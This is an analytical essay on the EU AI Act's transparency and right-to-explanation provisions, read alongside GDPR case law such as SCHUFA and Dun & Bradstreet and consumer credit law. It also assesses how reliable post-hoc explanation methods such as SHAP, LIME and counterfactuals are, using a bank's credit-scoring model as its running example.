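The Court of Justice sometimes draws conclusions from wording that was removed before adoption, as it did in the mineral water case, and a judge could do the same here. The negotiators considered a text that required the use of every available technical means, but adopted one that doesn't. It would be hard to read the same duty into "sufficiently transparent".

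The conclusion has to stay narrow, because the negotiators met in private and published no agreed reason for the change. They may have thought that Article 8 already covered part of what Parliament's text required, since providers must take the state of the art into account when they meet the requirements. But Article 8 imposes a weaker duty. Under it, the software company could consider a well-known explanation tool, find in tests that it was unreliable for the credit model, and leave it out. Under Parliament's text, the company would have had to show that no other available means could make the output interpretable.

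The drafting history also counts against the least demanding reading. The Council had proposed a version of Article 13(1) without the phrase about interpreting outputs, but the negotiators restored the phrase. A provider therefore can't plausibly claim that the legislators wanted only contact details, accuracy figures and maintenance dates.

The broken link with the right to an explanation is harder to interpret. Perhaps the governments did not want providers to bear the cost of explanations that deployers owe. Or the negotiators may have thought a bank could get the information it needs from the instructions, including what point (b)(iv) requires.

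Even Parliament's version would not clearly have banned black-box models. It required that users know "generally" how a system works, and it included an entry on how far a system can explain its decisions, which makes sense only if some systems explain them better than others. But choosing a simpler model is arguably one of the "technical means available", so supporters of a ban would have had a much stronger argument under Parliament's version than under the adopted text.

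### Readings that find a duty to explain

Sovrano and colleagues found two kinds of explainability in the Commission's 2021 draft. "User-empowering" explainability helps the user to interpret outputs and use the system correctly, and they base it on Article 13(1), its recital and Article 14(4)(c). "Compliance-oriented" explainability lets the provider and the authorities check that the system meets the law. Sovrano and colleagues base it on the second sentence of Article 13(1) and on the requirement that the technical documentation describe the system's general logic. The two overlap where a user has to notice a likely risk and suspend the system, because the user is then both operating it properly and helping to enforce the law.

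Gyevnar and colleagues build on this analysis and also use the April 2021 draft, although they mention some later amendments. They distinguish explanations created before a system runs from those created after it has made a decision. They count the instructions for use and much of the technical documentation as the first kind. For the second, they rely on Article 14, where they take "interpretation tools and methods" to refer to the research field of explainable AI. They say only that the relevant paragraphs "seem to" require explanations after a decision.

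Both papers find a duty to explain partly because they define explanation broadly. Sovrano and colleagues define explainability as "the potential of information to be used for explaining". By that definition, a clear manual makes a system more explainable, and hardly anyone would deny that the Act requires one. They also hold that a good explanation can be false. The Act is stricter on this point, because the instructions must be "correct" and the overseer must be able to interpret outputs "correctly".

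Sovrano and colleagues also do not try to limit the choice of model. They want measures of explainability to be "model-agnostic", meaning suited to every kind of AI system the Act regulates.

Gyevnar and colleagues warn against equating algorithmic explainability with legal transparency. In their view, the law treats transparency as a means to other ends, such as accountability, while researchers in explainable AI tend to treat it as an end in itself. Anyone who cites them to support a duty to explain a model's internal workings overlooks this warning.

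The adopted text weakens Gyevnar and colleagues' reading in some ways and strengthens it in others. The overseer no longer has to "fully" understand the system, which the researchers had thought impossible for black-box models, and explanation tools are now only an example. But the instructions now include entries on explaining and interpreting outputs, and Recital 27 mentions explainability. Their claim about explanations written in advance is at least as strong as before, while the one about explanations of single decisions still depends on Article 14(4)(c) and is still tentative.

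### A duty to make the system's functioning interpretable

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, reach a different conclusion from the same draft. They call it a "persistent myth" that EU law requires every AI-based decision to be explainable, and they think there is "arguably" no such obligation even for high-risk systems.

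Bordt and colleagues base their legal argument on Article 13 and on Recital 47 of the 2021 draft. That recital called for a "certain degree" of transparency, so that users could interpret outputs with the help of documentation and instructions. They conclude that the provider has to make it possible to interpret how the system works overall and how it reaches an output, but that nobody has to be able to trace completely how it processed its data. On this reading, the provider need not supply an explanation in the computer science sense.

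They support this by arguing that if Article 13 required complete traceability of the input data, no one could use black-box systems for high-risk purposes, including deep neural networks in medical devices. Such a ban might unduly hinder innovation if other measures could achieve the same aims.

Like Gyevnar and colleagues, Bordt and colleagues accept that the provider must describe how the system works and help the user make sense of its outputs. Gyevnar and colleagues call this explainability, and Bordt and colleagues call it interpretable functioning. They disagree in substance only about whether the provider must also supply an account of each decision. The conclusion of Bordt and colleagues fits the adopted Article 13 well, especially since Recital 72 also refers to how the system works. However, they pay little attention to the overseer's power under Article 14 to reverse a particular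 output, which is the best argument for requiring an account of each decision.

Bordt and colleagues asked the legislators to clarify whether explainability was a separate obligation or only a component of transparency. The Act only partly clarifies this. Recital 27 treats explainability as a component of transparency, while Article 86 gives some affected people a separate right to an explanation. Article 13 is hardly clearer on this than it was in 2021.

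### Technical papers that treat the question as settled

Many computer scientists now write as if the Act plainly required explainability, and some describe provisions it does not contain. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) quotes Article 13(1) with the word "users", which comes from the 2021 draft. This error makes little difference to the duty, but the paper also defines transparency as making a system's internal mechanisms understandable to people without a technical background. Article 13 is instead about transparency to deployers, and Recital 72 allows providers to take deployers' knowledge into account.

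*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) goes further and describes the Act as promoting "transparency by design rather than relying on post-hoc explainability". The Act's words "designed and developed" support the phrase "transparency by design", but nothing in its text supports the rest of the claim. Building a post-hoc tool into a system before sale is also a design decision, and Article 14(4)(c) mentions interpretation tools without excluding post-hoc ones.

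Buscemi and colleagues, in their framework for checking high-risk systems, read Article 13 as covering a system's "decision-making logic" and as serving users, regulators and auditors. They also include model explainability, which they would test with local explanation methods, and telling end users that AI is in use. This is a sensible programme for an engineering team, but it places requirements from other provisions under Article 13. Regulators get their information through the technical documentation, and Article 50 covers disclosure to the public. The local explanations go beyond what Article 13 expressly requires.

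Two papers from 2026 stay closer to the adopted text. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes Recital 72 accurately. The relevant item on its checklist, whether the system is transparent enough for deployers to use it appropriately and interpret its output, adds nothing to Article 13(1). Günther and colleagues refer to "transparency and explainability obligations set by the EU AI Act". This is uncontroversial if they mean the right in Article 86, which they introduce as applying "under certain circumstances". They claim only that their explanation cards might help put some of the Act's provisions into practice.

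Papers based on the draft Act, including those by Sovrano, Gyevnar and Bordt and their colleagues, cite Recital 47 on opacity and transparency. In the adopted Act, Recital 47 covers product safety, and the passage on transparency is in Recital 72, with different wording. A paper that still cites Recital 47 for the duty to make AI systems comprehensible is therefore relying on draft text that never became law.

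### Explanation as a substitute for disclosure

Busuioc and colleagues object that discussions of AI have replaced transparency with explanation. They argue that transparency originally meant letting people see something for themselves, whereas in an explanation the party holding the information decides what to tell them. With a post-hoc tool, the provider often builds a second model to describe the first. The provider has a strong interest in how that description looks, and outsiders cannot independently check whether it is accurate. The original model can stay secret, and the explanation makes that secrecy seem acceptable.

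The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what is at stake. The tax authorities used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Families who were wrongly accused fell into debt and bankruptcy. When victims challenged the system, officials told them they could not access the algorithm's inputs. Some officials reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

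Busuioc and colleagues find three possible readings of Article 13(1) in the Commission's 2021 text. On a minimalist reading, the provider tells users how to interpret the output, for instance by listing likely biases and underlying assumptions. On a more expansive reading, the provider explains how the system arrives at its results. On a third, which treats transparency as disclosure, users must get information about the system and its decision logic. They think this range of readings leaves providers a great deal of freedom. A provider could comply with the rules on instructions by treating the system entirely as a black box and supplying statistics about its outputs.

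Their criticism also applies to most of the adopted article, whose first paragraph barely changed. The new entries on explaining and interpreting outputs add to what the provider tells the deployer. The criticism is somewhat overstated where it suggests that nobody can check the provider's account, because false instructions breach Article 13(2) and authorities can compare the instructions with the technical documentation. But for most Annex III systems no outsider checks anything before sale, so a misleading account could go uncorrected for years.

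Disclosure has its own limits. If the software company gave the bank a printout of the 600 trees, the loan officers would understand no more than before. A working copy that the bank's analysts could test freely would be far more useful, but the company would be much less willing to provide one. Busuioc and colleagues accept that disclosure is only a first step, and that someone competent must then examine what was disclosed.

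If they are right, a stricter duty to explain would not necessarily make the credit model more transparent. The company could attach a fluent explanation to every refusal and still not let anyone test the model, while a bank with a plain manual and full access might discover that the model penalises younger applicants. Busuioc and colleagues add that transparency towards users often does little for the people at risk, because in most public-sector uses the danger is to the citizen and not to the authority that operates the system. Similarly, the bank could understand the credit model thoroughly and comply with every instruction while the applicant still did not know why the model refused the loan.

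## Explanations owed to the person affected

Three EU laws may entitle the loan applicant to an explanation: Article 86 of the AI Act, the GDPR and the revised Consumer Credit Directive. All three put the duty to explain on the bank, so the applicant would not have to deal with the software company.

### Article 86

Article 86, reprinted in full in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), lets a person ask for an explanation if a deployer made a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. This includes systems used for credit scoring and recruitment. The article doesn't cover Annex I products, so a patient injured by a surgical robot has no claim under it. Critical infrastructure is the only Annex III area it excludes.

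A decision can be made "on the basis of" a system's output even when a person makes the final call. A loan officer who reads the score, thinks about it and then refuses the loan has still used the output. In this respect, Article 86 is wider than the GDPR right discussed below.

The decision must have legal effects for the person or affect them to a similar degree, "in a way that they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Applicants therefore don't have to prove discrimination before they ask, which would be hard without the explanation. A court would probably still check that the effect was significant. A refused loan should qualify, since the GDPR's recital on automated decisions gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

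The deployer then owes "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things. The first is the AI system's role in the procedure. The bank could explain this role by describing its decision procedure, including the loan officer's power to overturn a refusal.

The second is "the main elements of the decision taken", which is harder to define because it refers to the decision and not to the model's output. If the officer refused the loan because the payslips looked forged, the payslips are the main element, and the bank can say so without knowing anything about the model's 600 trees. But if the officer upheld the model's refusal after 28 seconds, as in the log entry shown earlier, the decision contains little besides the model's output. Telling the applicant "the model refused you" would only repeat what the bank has already said about the system's role. The bank therefore probably has to name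 the facts about the applicant that led to the refusal, though Article 86 does not mention code, weights or calculations.

The article sets no deadline or form for the explanation. Its second paragraph allows exceptions under EU law, or under national law that complies with EU law. Under its third paragraph, the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

### Overlap with consumer credit law

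Górski argues that this third paragraph excludes credit scoring from Article 86, because the Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to an explanation. Under Article 18(8)(a) of the directive, when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, a year before the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to credit models.

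Górski is probably right about an ordinary consumer loan. But "to the extent that" suggests that Article 86 still covers cases the directive does not. A self-employed plumber who borrows to buy a van for work is not a consumer under the directive, but the bank's model still evaluates a natural person's creditworthiness, so Article 86 should apply. It may also apply if the bank refuses a consumer for a reason unrelated to creditworthiness.

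| | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The deployer | The controller, meaning whoever determines why and how to process the data | The lender |
| Which decisions | Significant decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing |
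| What they must explain | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision |

Article 86 matters most where no other law gives the affected person a right to an explanation. For example, a recruiter may read a software-generated ranking of candidates and reject those near the bottom after properly reviewing their CVs. The decision is not solely automated, and hiring in general has no equivalent of the credit directive. Article 86 may then be the rejected candidate's only EU right to an explanation. A 2025 paper by the legal scholars Kaminski and Malgieri is about the right to explanation in the AI Act.

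### The GDPR right and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) supports these rights by entitling the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

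The word "solely" left a loophole. A credit agency could argue that it only calculates scores and decides nothing, while a bank could argue that it decides but doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), an applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had scored them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights and said that its clients made the decisions.

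The Court of Justice rejected this division of labour. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, summarises the judgment as holding that the score itself is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract. The agency was therefore accountable for a score that effectively decided the outcome, even though someone else issued the refusal.

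The bank in the loan example runs the model itself, so the facts differ from those in *SCHUFA*. The court's reasoning could still apply if an officer upholds nearly every refusal within half a minute. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, a commentary on a pending case, argues that under the *SCHUFA* test a human signature at the end of a document proves very little. But if the bank's officers regularly overturned a fifth of the model's refusals, the bank could credibly say that its decisions were not solely automated. The applicant would then have to rely on the credit directive or Article 86.

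More case law on the scope of Article 22 may follow. The Austrian consumer association VKI has sued the online shop Universal Versand for automatically refusing customers payment options such as instalments because of their credit rating. According to MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025), an Austrian court has asked the Court of Justice whether this counts as automated decision-making (C-568/25).

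Proposed changes to the GDPR could also affect the applicant. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, separately from the AI Act amendments, to reword Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal keeps the right to contest such decisions. It would also let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might try to use that against an applicant who is collecting evidence for a discrimination claim.

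### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

*SCHUFA* left open how much a company must tell someone who asks about the "logic involved". The Court of Justice (CJEU) answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain. The agency went to court, claiming its method was a trade secret, and lost in 2019.

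CK still got no further information. The agency had told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the 2019 decision, thought this was enough. There were also clear signs that the information was wrong. The score the agency had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over a payment of €10 a month.

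The Vienna court that heard CK's next challenge appointed an expert, who thought she should receive at least:

- the personal data behind each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores calculated by the same rule over twelve months, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

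Lenaerts, whose account of the Court's methods appeared earlier, presided over the case, and the judgment follows those methods closely. The judges compared the language versions of "meaningful", found that some stress usefulness or relevance while others stress importance, and treated these meanings as complementary. They then considered the provision's purpose. People can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result in their case.

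Before this judgment, one could argue that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but not in Article 15 or Article 22. The Court used the recital to interpret a vague article, which *Nilsson* allows. That helps the case for a purposive reading of Article 13 of the AI Act. However, the purpose here was to let an ordinary person contest a decision, which led the Court away from technical detail.

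The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in reaching the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The Court added that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. A printout of the 600 trees would fail for this reason. Of the five levels of explanation, the Court asked for the general logic and the reasons for one output, and treated disclosure of the internal computation alone as insufficient.

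Under the judgment, the Vienna court could find that the agency complies if it tells CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and rerunning the 600-tree model with a different balance or age produces one.

Two other passages are stricter. The controller must explain its processing however complex it is, so a bank can't refuse on the grounds that nobody understands its model. The explanation must also describe the procedure "actually applied", not just a plausible one. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the real result, including why that result differed from the one it had told CK about. If the bank's explanation tool identified income as the decisive factor when it was really age, the bank would not have explained the procedure it actually applied, even if the letter was easy to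 read.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow this blanket exclusion. A company that believes the requested information contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give it to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

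This partly solves the Vienna court's problem of how to check the agency's explanation. CK might never see twelve months of other people's scores, but a judge could examine them to see whether the explanation was true. This helps only people who take their case to court, and few will do that over a phone contract.

The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment interprets the GDPR and does not mention Article 86 of the AI Act. But the wording is close ("meaningful information" in the GDPR, "meaningful explanations" in Article 86), and in both laws the explanation goes to the person affected. A judge would very likely start from the judgment when reading Article 86. Article 86 has no rule on trade secrets, and the same balancing would be a natural way to deal with them.

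### Two letters to the applicant

Suppose the loan applicant writes to the bank and asks why it refused the loan. The bank might reply:

> An automated system assessed your application using your age, income and account balance. Your score was 0.14. We enclose a technical description of the algorithm. We cannot give further details because the model is our supplier's trade secret.

This letter would probably fail under all three laws. It names the data, but the applicant can't tell whether 0.14 is high or low, what counted against them, or whether a person was involved. The enclosure doesn't help, for the reason the Court gave about formulas. The bank also decided the trade secret question itself, which it should have left to the authority or a court.

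A better reply would use the results from rerunning the model:

> We refused your application because our credit model estimated a 14% risk that you would not repay the loan, and we normally refuse applications above 10%. The loan officer who looked at your case could have asked a manager for an exception but did not. The model estimates risk from patterns in past loans, and it used three facts about you: your age (32), your income ($50,000) and your account balance on 14 March ($4,000). Your balance and your age both counted against you. The model would have approved the loan if your balance had been $6,000 or if you had been 45, even if nothing else had changed. An extra $5,000 of income would have made no difference. These results apply to the version of the model we used that day and do not guarantee a future approval. If any of these facts is wrong, or you think the decision is unfair,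 you can send us your comments and ask for a new review.

This explanation would probably be enough. It describes the model's role and the main elements of the decision, which satisfies Article 86. It also includes the kind of information the Court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet*, about how changes in the data would affect the result. It doesn't mention decision trees, and the supplier discloses very little.

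The bank's lawyers would want to cut the sentence about age because it practically invites a complaint. Without it, though, the bank could hardly claim to have explained the principles it actually applied. A company with something to hide therefore has a reason not to examine its own model too closely, since it can't be accused of concealing what it never tested. The Court's remark about complexity should make that strategy risky.

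### Article 86 reaches the Court

Courts in Bulgaria have already asked the Court of Justice (CJEU) about Article 86. In the first case, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025), the customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86(1). The CJEU's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) sets out the 17 questions that the Sofia District Court referred. They include whether consumers have a right to know which algorithm calculates their invoices and what goes into it, whether a judge can demand the source code, and whether lawyers or senior judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards" must be involved when a company uses such a system.

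The case is poorly suited to answering these questions because Annex III does not list phone billing, so Article 86 would not cover the invoices even if it applied in full. The Sofia court sent a second request in the same dispute in July 2025. The Court of Justice dismissed it as manifestly inadmissible that December because it contained too little information, as the CJEU's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) records.

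The other case, C-245/25, is a dispute between two insurers. A court expert prepared a report using software that simulates road accidents, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). One of the ten questions is whether Article 86 requires the expert to fully explain the algorithm behind every calculation. According to EU Law Radar, a yes would prevent courts from using proprietary software, because no vendor will disclose so much, while a no would limit explanations to what the software licence allows. *Dun & Bradstreet* offers a middle course, in which the parties get an intelligible explanation and only the judge sees the secret details.

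The Court may never reach the Article 86 question. EU Law Radar doubts that the software is high-risk on a literal reading, because Annex III covers systems that assist judicial authorities, and an expert is not a judicial authority. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that neither reference could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86. Both disputes arose before the article's earliest possible start date. The first useful ruling on Article 86 will more likely come from a case brought by a job applicant or a borrower some years from now.

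### Justification as well as explanation

In the second letter, the bank tells the applicant that their age counted against them, but not why it thinks it is allowed to use age this way. Górski believes the law should require that explanation too, and argues that "justifiable AI" is a better standard than explainable AI.

Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is what supports it. A chemist might think of a structure in a dream and then defend it with experiments. In Górski's view, technical explanations belong to the context of discovery because they describe a system's internal logic, while a consumer needs a justification, meaning reasons that are acceptable under legal, procedural and social norms. Without such reasons, Górski writes, companies can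 comply formally with transparency rules while consumers learn nothing they can use. Despite the paper's title, Górski would keep technical explanations, but proposes reading the right to an explanation broadly so that it also covers a legal justification.

Credit law gives some idea of what a justification would have to contain. Under Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive, lenders must assess creditworthiness using relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The bank could easily defend using the account balance under this rule. Age would be harder to defend because it is not a financial circumstance, and "younger borrowers defaulted more often in our data" might not persuade a judge. A bank that had to write this defence before using the model might well drop age as an input.

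People are good at justifying decisions they made for other reasons. If the bank owed only a justification, it could refuse the applicant because of their age and then cite low savings. A judge's written reasons raise a similar worry, but a higher court can at least test whether they support the judgment, whereas a respectable reason for refusing this applicant might have played no part in the model's score. *Dun & Bradstreet* rules this out under the GDPR, because the controller must explain what it actually did. A justification is therefore useful only in addition to a truthful explanation.

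It is doubtful whether current law already requires a justification of the decision. "The main elements of the decision taken" could include its legal grounds, but "explanations" more naturally means an account of how the decision came about. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court wanted people to understand the reasons so that they could contest them, which leaves for later the argument about whether those reasons are good enough.

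### From the bank's duty to the software company's

These rights are against the bank, but they might force the company that sells the software to build an explainable system. The bank must explain its refusals, and it can't do that with a system nobody can explain.

The first step is sound for decisions the three laws cover. The second is also true, but only at the level the laws require. To write the better of the two letters, the bank needed to know which inputs the model used and what happened when the bank changed them, but it did not need to follow the model's computation.

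The last step, from what the bank needs to what the company owes, has a gap. Article 86 imposes no duty on providers, and the negotiators dropped Parliament's wording that would have connected it to Article 13. If the bank buys a system it can't explain, the bank is in breach, not the company.

*SCHUFA* is the best authority for requiring software companies to explain credit decisions to applicants, because the Court moved responsibility from the lender to the agency that produced the score. But SCHUFA held the applicant's data and calculated the score itself. A company whose software runs on the bank's computers may never learn that the applicant exists. If it sold finished credit scores to banks instead, it would be in much the same position as SCHUFA and would owe applicants an explanation directly.

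The company still faces commercial pressure. Because the bank cannot use complexity as an excuse, a sensible bank will refuse to buy a credit model unless it can get explanations from it, and will write this into the contract. To sell to banks, the company will probably have to provide a test facility or an explanation tool. It would not have to replace the 600 trees with a scorecard, provided that the tool's explanations of refusals are true.

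## How reliable post-hoc explanations are

A software company that wants to keep its 600-tree credit model will probably add SHAP, LIME or a counterfactual search to explain the model's outputs. All three can work by running the model on altered applications, so nobody has to read the trees. But they measure different things, and a loan officer who confuses them can draw a false conclusion even when the calculation is correct.

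### SHAP

SHAP divides a model's output among its inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members. The first step is to work out what the model would predict on average if only some of the applicant's details were fixed. For "balance only", the program keeps the $4,000, fills in ages and incomes from many other applicants, runs the model on each combination and averages the results. Suppose it gets these figures for the refused applicant:

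| Details held fixed | Average estimated risk |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Age | 10% |
| Income | 8% |
| Balance | 12% |
| Age and income | 9% |
| Age and balance | 15% |
| Income and balance | 11% |
| All three | 14% |

Fixing the balance adds 3 points when nothing else is fixed (9% to 12%), but 5 points when age is already fixed (10% to 15%). SHAP averages such steps over every order in which the details could be added. Günther and colleagues give the formula in their paper on explanation cards:

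$$\phi_i=\sum_{A\,\subseteq\,N\setminus\{i\}} w(A)\,\bigl[v(A\cup\{i\})-v(A)\bigr],\qquad w(A)=\frac{|A|!\,(n-1-|A|)!}{n!}$$

Here *N* is the full set of inputs, *n* is their number (three), *A* is any group of inputs that leaves out input *i*, and *v*(*A*) is the figure in the table for that group. The weight *w*(*A*) is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *A* come before *i*. For the balance, the sum is 1/3 × 3 + 1/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 3 + 1/3 × 5 = 4 points. Age gets 2 points and income gets −1. The three values add up to 5 points, the difference between the average applicant's 9% and this applicant's 14%.

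The figure in "balance: +4" compares the applicant with a mix of other people. Nobody can tell from it what would happen at $6,000, but an officer could easily take it to mean that a higher balance would have fixed the problem.

Günther and colleagues found a similar problem in a model that predicts heart disease. In a chart of one patient and 50 similar ones, the SHAP values for age rose with age, so a doctor would expect the patient's predicted risk to rise too. When the researchers changed only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell. The chart shows only age's share of the prediction, and a change in age can also alter the shares of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise. SHAP values match the effect of changing an input only if the model is additive, meaning that each input's contribution doesn't depend on the other inputs. A scorecard is additive, but the credit model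 in the table isn't, because the balance adds 3 or 5 points depending on age.

### LIME

LIME, the tool in Creel's example of a flu diagnosis, works in four steps:

1. Create many slightly altered copies of the application.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results and report its coefficients.

For the refused applicant, it might report that each extra $1,000 in the account lowers the estimated risk by 2 points.

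The explanation depends on how far the copies spread. If their balances all lie within $100 of $4,000, and no tree has a cut-off in that range, the balance gets a coefficient of zero. If they spread over $3,000, the balance may be the most important input. Neither setting is a mistake. The copies are also random, so a second run can give a different explanation.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have led to a different result. Ideally, the program finds the closest application that the model would approve. Someone first has to decide what "closest" means, for example whether $2,000 more in the account is a smaller change than 13 more years of age.

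In practice, the programs use shortcuts and may miss the closest case. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call a counterfactual "strong" if it is the closest case that changes the result and "weak" if it changes the result but need not be the closest. The credit model would approve the loan at $6,000, but a program could stop searching at $14,000, which the model also approves. The bank would then truthfully tell the applicant that saving another $10,000 would get the loan approved, even though $2,000 would be enough.

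### Is the advice to save $10,000 sound?

Suppose the applicant follows this advice, gets a raise to $55,000, saves for two years and applies again at 34 with $14,600. The program checked only one case: age 32, income $50,000, balance $14,000. To rely on the advice, the applicant has to make assumptions about the cases in between and beyond. Günther and colleagues state them formally, for a model that approves anyone whose score *f*(*x*) is at least *t*:

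- **Monotonicity:** more money never turns an approval into a refusal. Starting from the recommended case *x*, *f*(*x* + λ*e*) ≥ *t* for every λ ≥ 0, where *e* stands for one unit of balance.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** the model approves everyone in a box around the recommended case. Each input has a lower and an upper limit, and *f*(*x*) ≥ *t* whenever all the inputs lie between their limits.
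- **Stability around the input:** the model also refuses people similar to the applicant, and the same change would get them approved.

The applicant needs the first two. The third matters more to an officer who gives the same advice to several customers.

A tree-based model guarantees none of this. If a few past borrowers with balances around $14,600 happened to default, the model may refuse people in that range but approve people at $14,000. The box might also end at age 33. Monotonicity alone doesn't help much, because it covers only people who match the recommended case in everything except the balance. Even if every balance above $14,000 is enough for a 32-year-old earning exactly $50,000, it might not be enough for one earning $50,001. Günther and colleagues prove that if a counterfactual has monotonicity but neither kind of stability, the recipient can't reliably infer anything from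 it about the model's other decisions.

The company can check much of this with little computation. It could run the model on 5,500 applications, covering every combination of five ages, eleven incomes and a hundred balances, and see where the approvals stop. The applicant can't do that, and neither can a bank that receives only the explanation.

### When an explanation carries no information

In their 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues ask what a recipient can learn from an explanation even when the provider is honest and the calculation is exact. Suppose an officer knows only that the model belongs to some class, such as decision trees. After seeing the refusal, the officer can rule out every tree that would have approved this applicant. Call the remaining trees *F*-predict, and call those that would also have produced the same explanation *F*-explain. The explanation is informative if,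 for a random sample *S* of other applicants,

$$\Pr_{S}\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

In words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a pattern of results for other people that the refusal alone left possible. This is a very low bar, and common methods still fail it for complex models:

| Method | Uninformative if the officer knows only that | Becomes informative if |
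|---|---|---|
| Gradients, which LIME approximates | the model is a smooth function | its slope can't change quickly |
| SHAP | the model is a tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchors, rules such as "balance under $5,000 and age under 35" | the model is a tree of any depth and the rule has exceptions | the depth is limited or the rule has no exceptions |
| Weak counterfactuals | the model is a tree of any depth | the depth is limited |

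Strong counterfactuals are informative for decision trees of any depth, because they guarantee that the model would refuse anyone closer to the applicant than the case the counterfactual describes.

The proof for SHAP uses the fact that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A decision tree with unlimited branches can put every other applicant in a tiny region that avoids those values, and give any output there. The same SHAP values are therefore compatible with any set of decisions about other people. This holds for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more doesn't help.

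The theorem concerns what a recipient can rule out with certainty, and it doesn't show that SHAP values are false. It leaves open whether many explanations could make some models much less likely than others. It also assumes that inputs vary continuously, so that no two applicants share an exact value, whereas thousands share an age in whole years. The credit model's sum of 600 trees can be rewritten as one very large tree of limited depth, so SHAP is informative about the model, but the limit is so high that an officer gains almost nothing from knowing it. An explanation therefore needs to come with a fact about the model, such as how quickly its output can change.

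### Explanations from a party with something to hide

A bank that expects a discrimination complaint has a motive to pick the most harmless explanation available. Bordt and colleagues call such settings adversarial, in contrast to cooperative ones such as debugging, and ran experiments to show how much choice the explaining party has:

- On US census data with 12 inputs, they applied four methods to one prediction about one person's income. SHAP gave a large share to the person's age, while DiCE, a counterfactual tool, ranked capital gains highest.
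- On German credit data with 20 inputs, a model made of many trees had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.
- For a typical person in the same data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the trees (76% accurate) also worked for a simpler statistical model (74% accurate).
- On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even for patients on whom they agreed.
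- On breast cancer data, they trained one model properly, with 96% accuracy, and another on random labels. The SHAP charts of the two were hard to tell apart.

The third and fourth results are less damaging than they look. Different models can reach the same prediction in different ways, so truthful explanations of them should differ. Still, these results show that a company can change its explanations by switching to an equally accurate model. The random-label test is more worrying, because an inspector who saw only the charts might not notice that a model had learned nothing. However, Bordt and colleagues compared the charts of only a handful of people, by eye, and did not measure how often this happens. They accept that the four methods in the census experiment measure different things, but point out that nothing obliges a provider to choose one over another.

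The second result matters most for the refused loan. All of the hundred or so counterfactuals are true, so the bank can send the applicant the one about the balance instead of the one about age. *Dun & Bradstreet* limits this choice for automated decisions, but to rely on the ruling, the applicant would first have to suspect that the explanation left something out.

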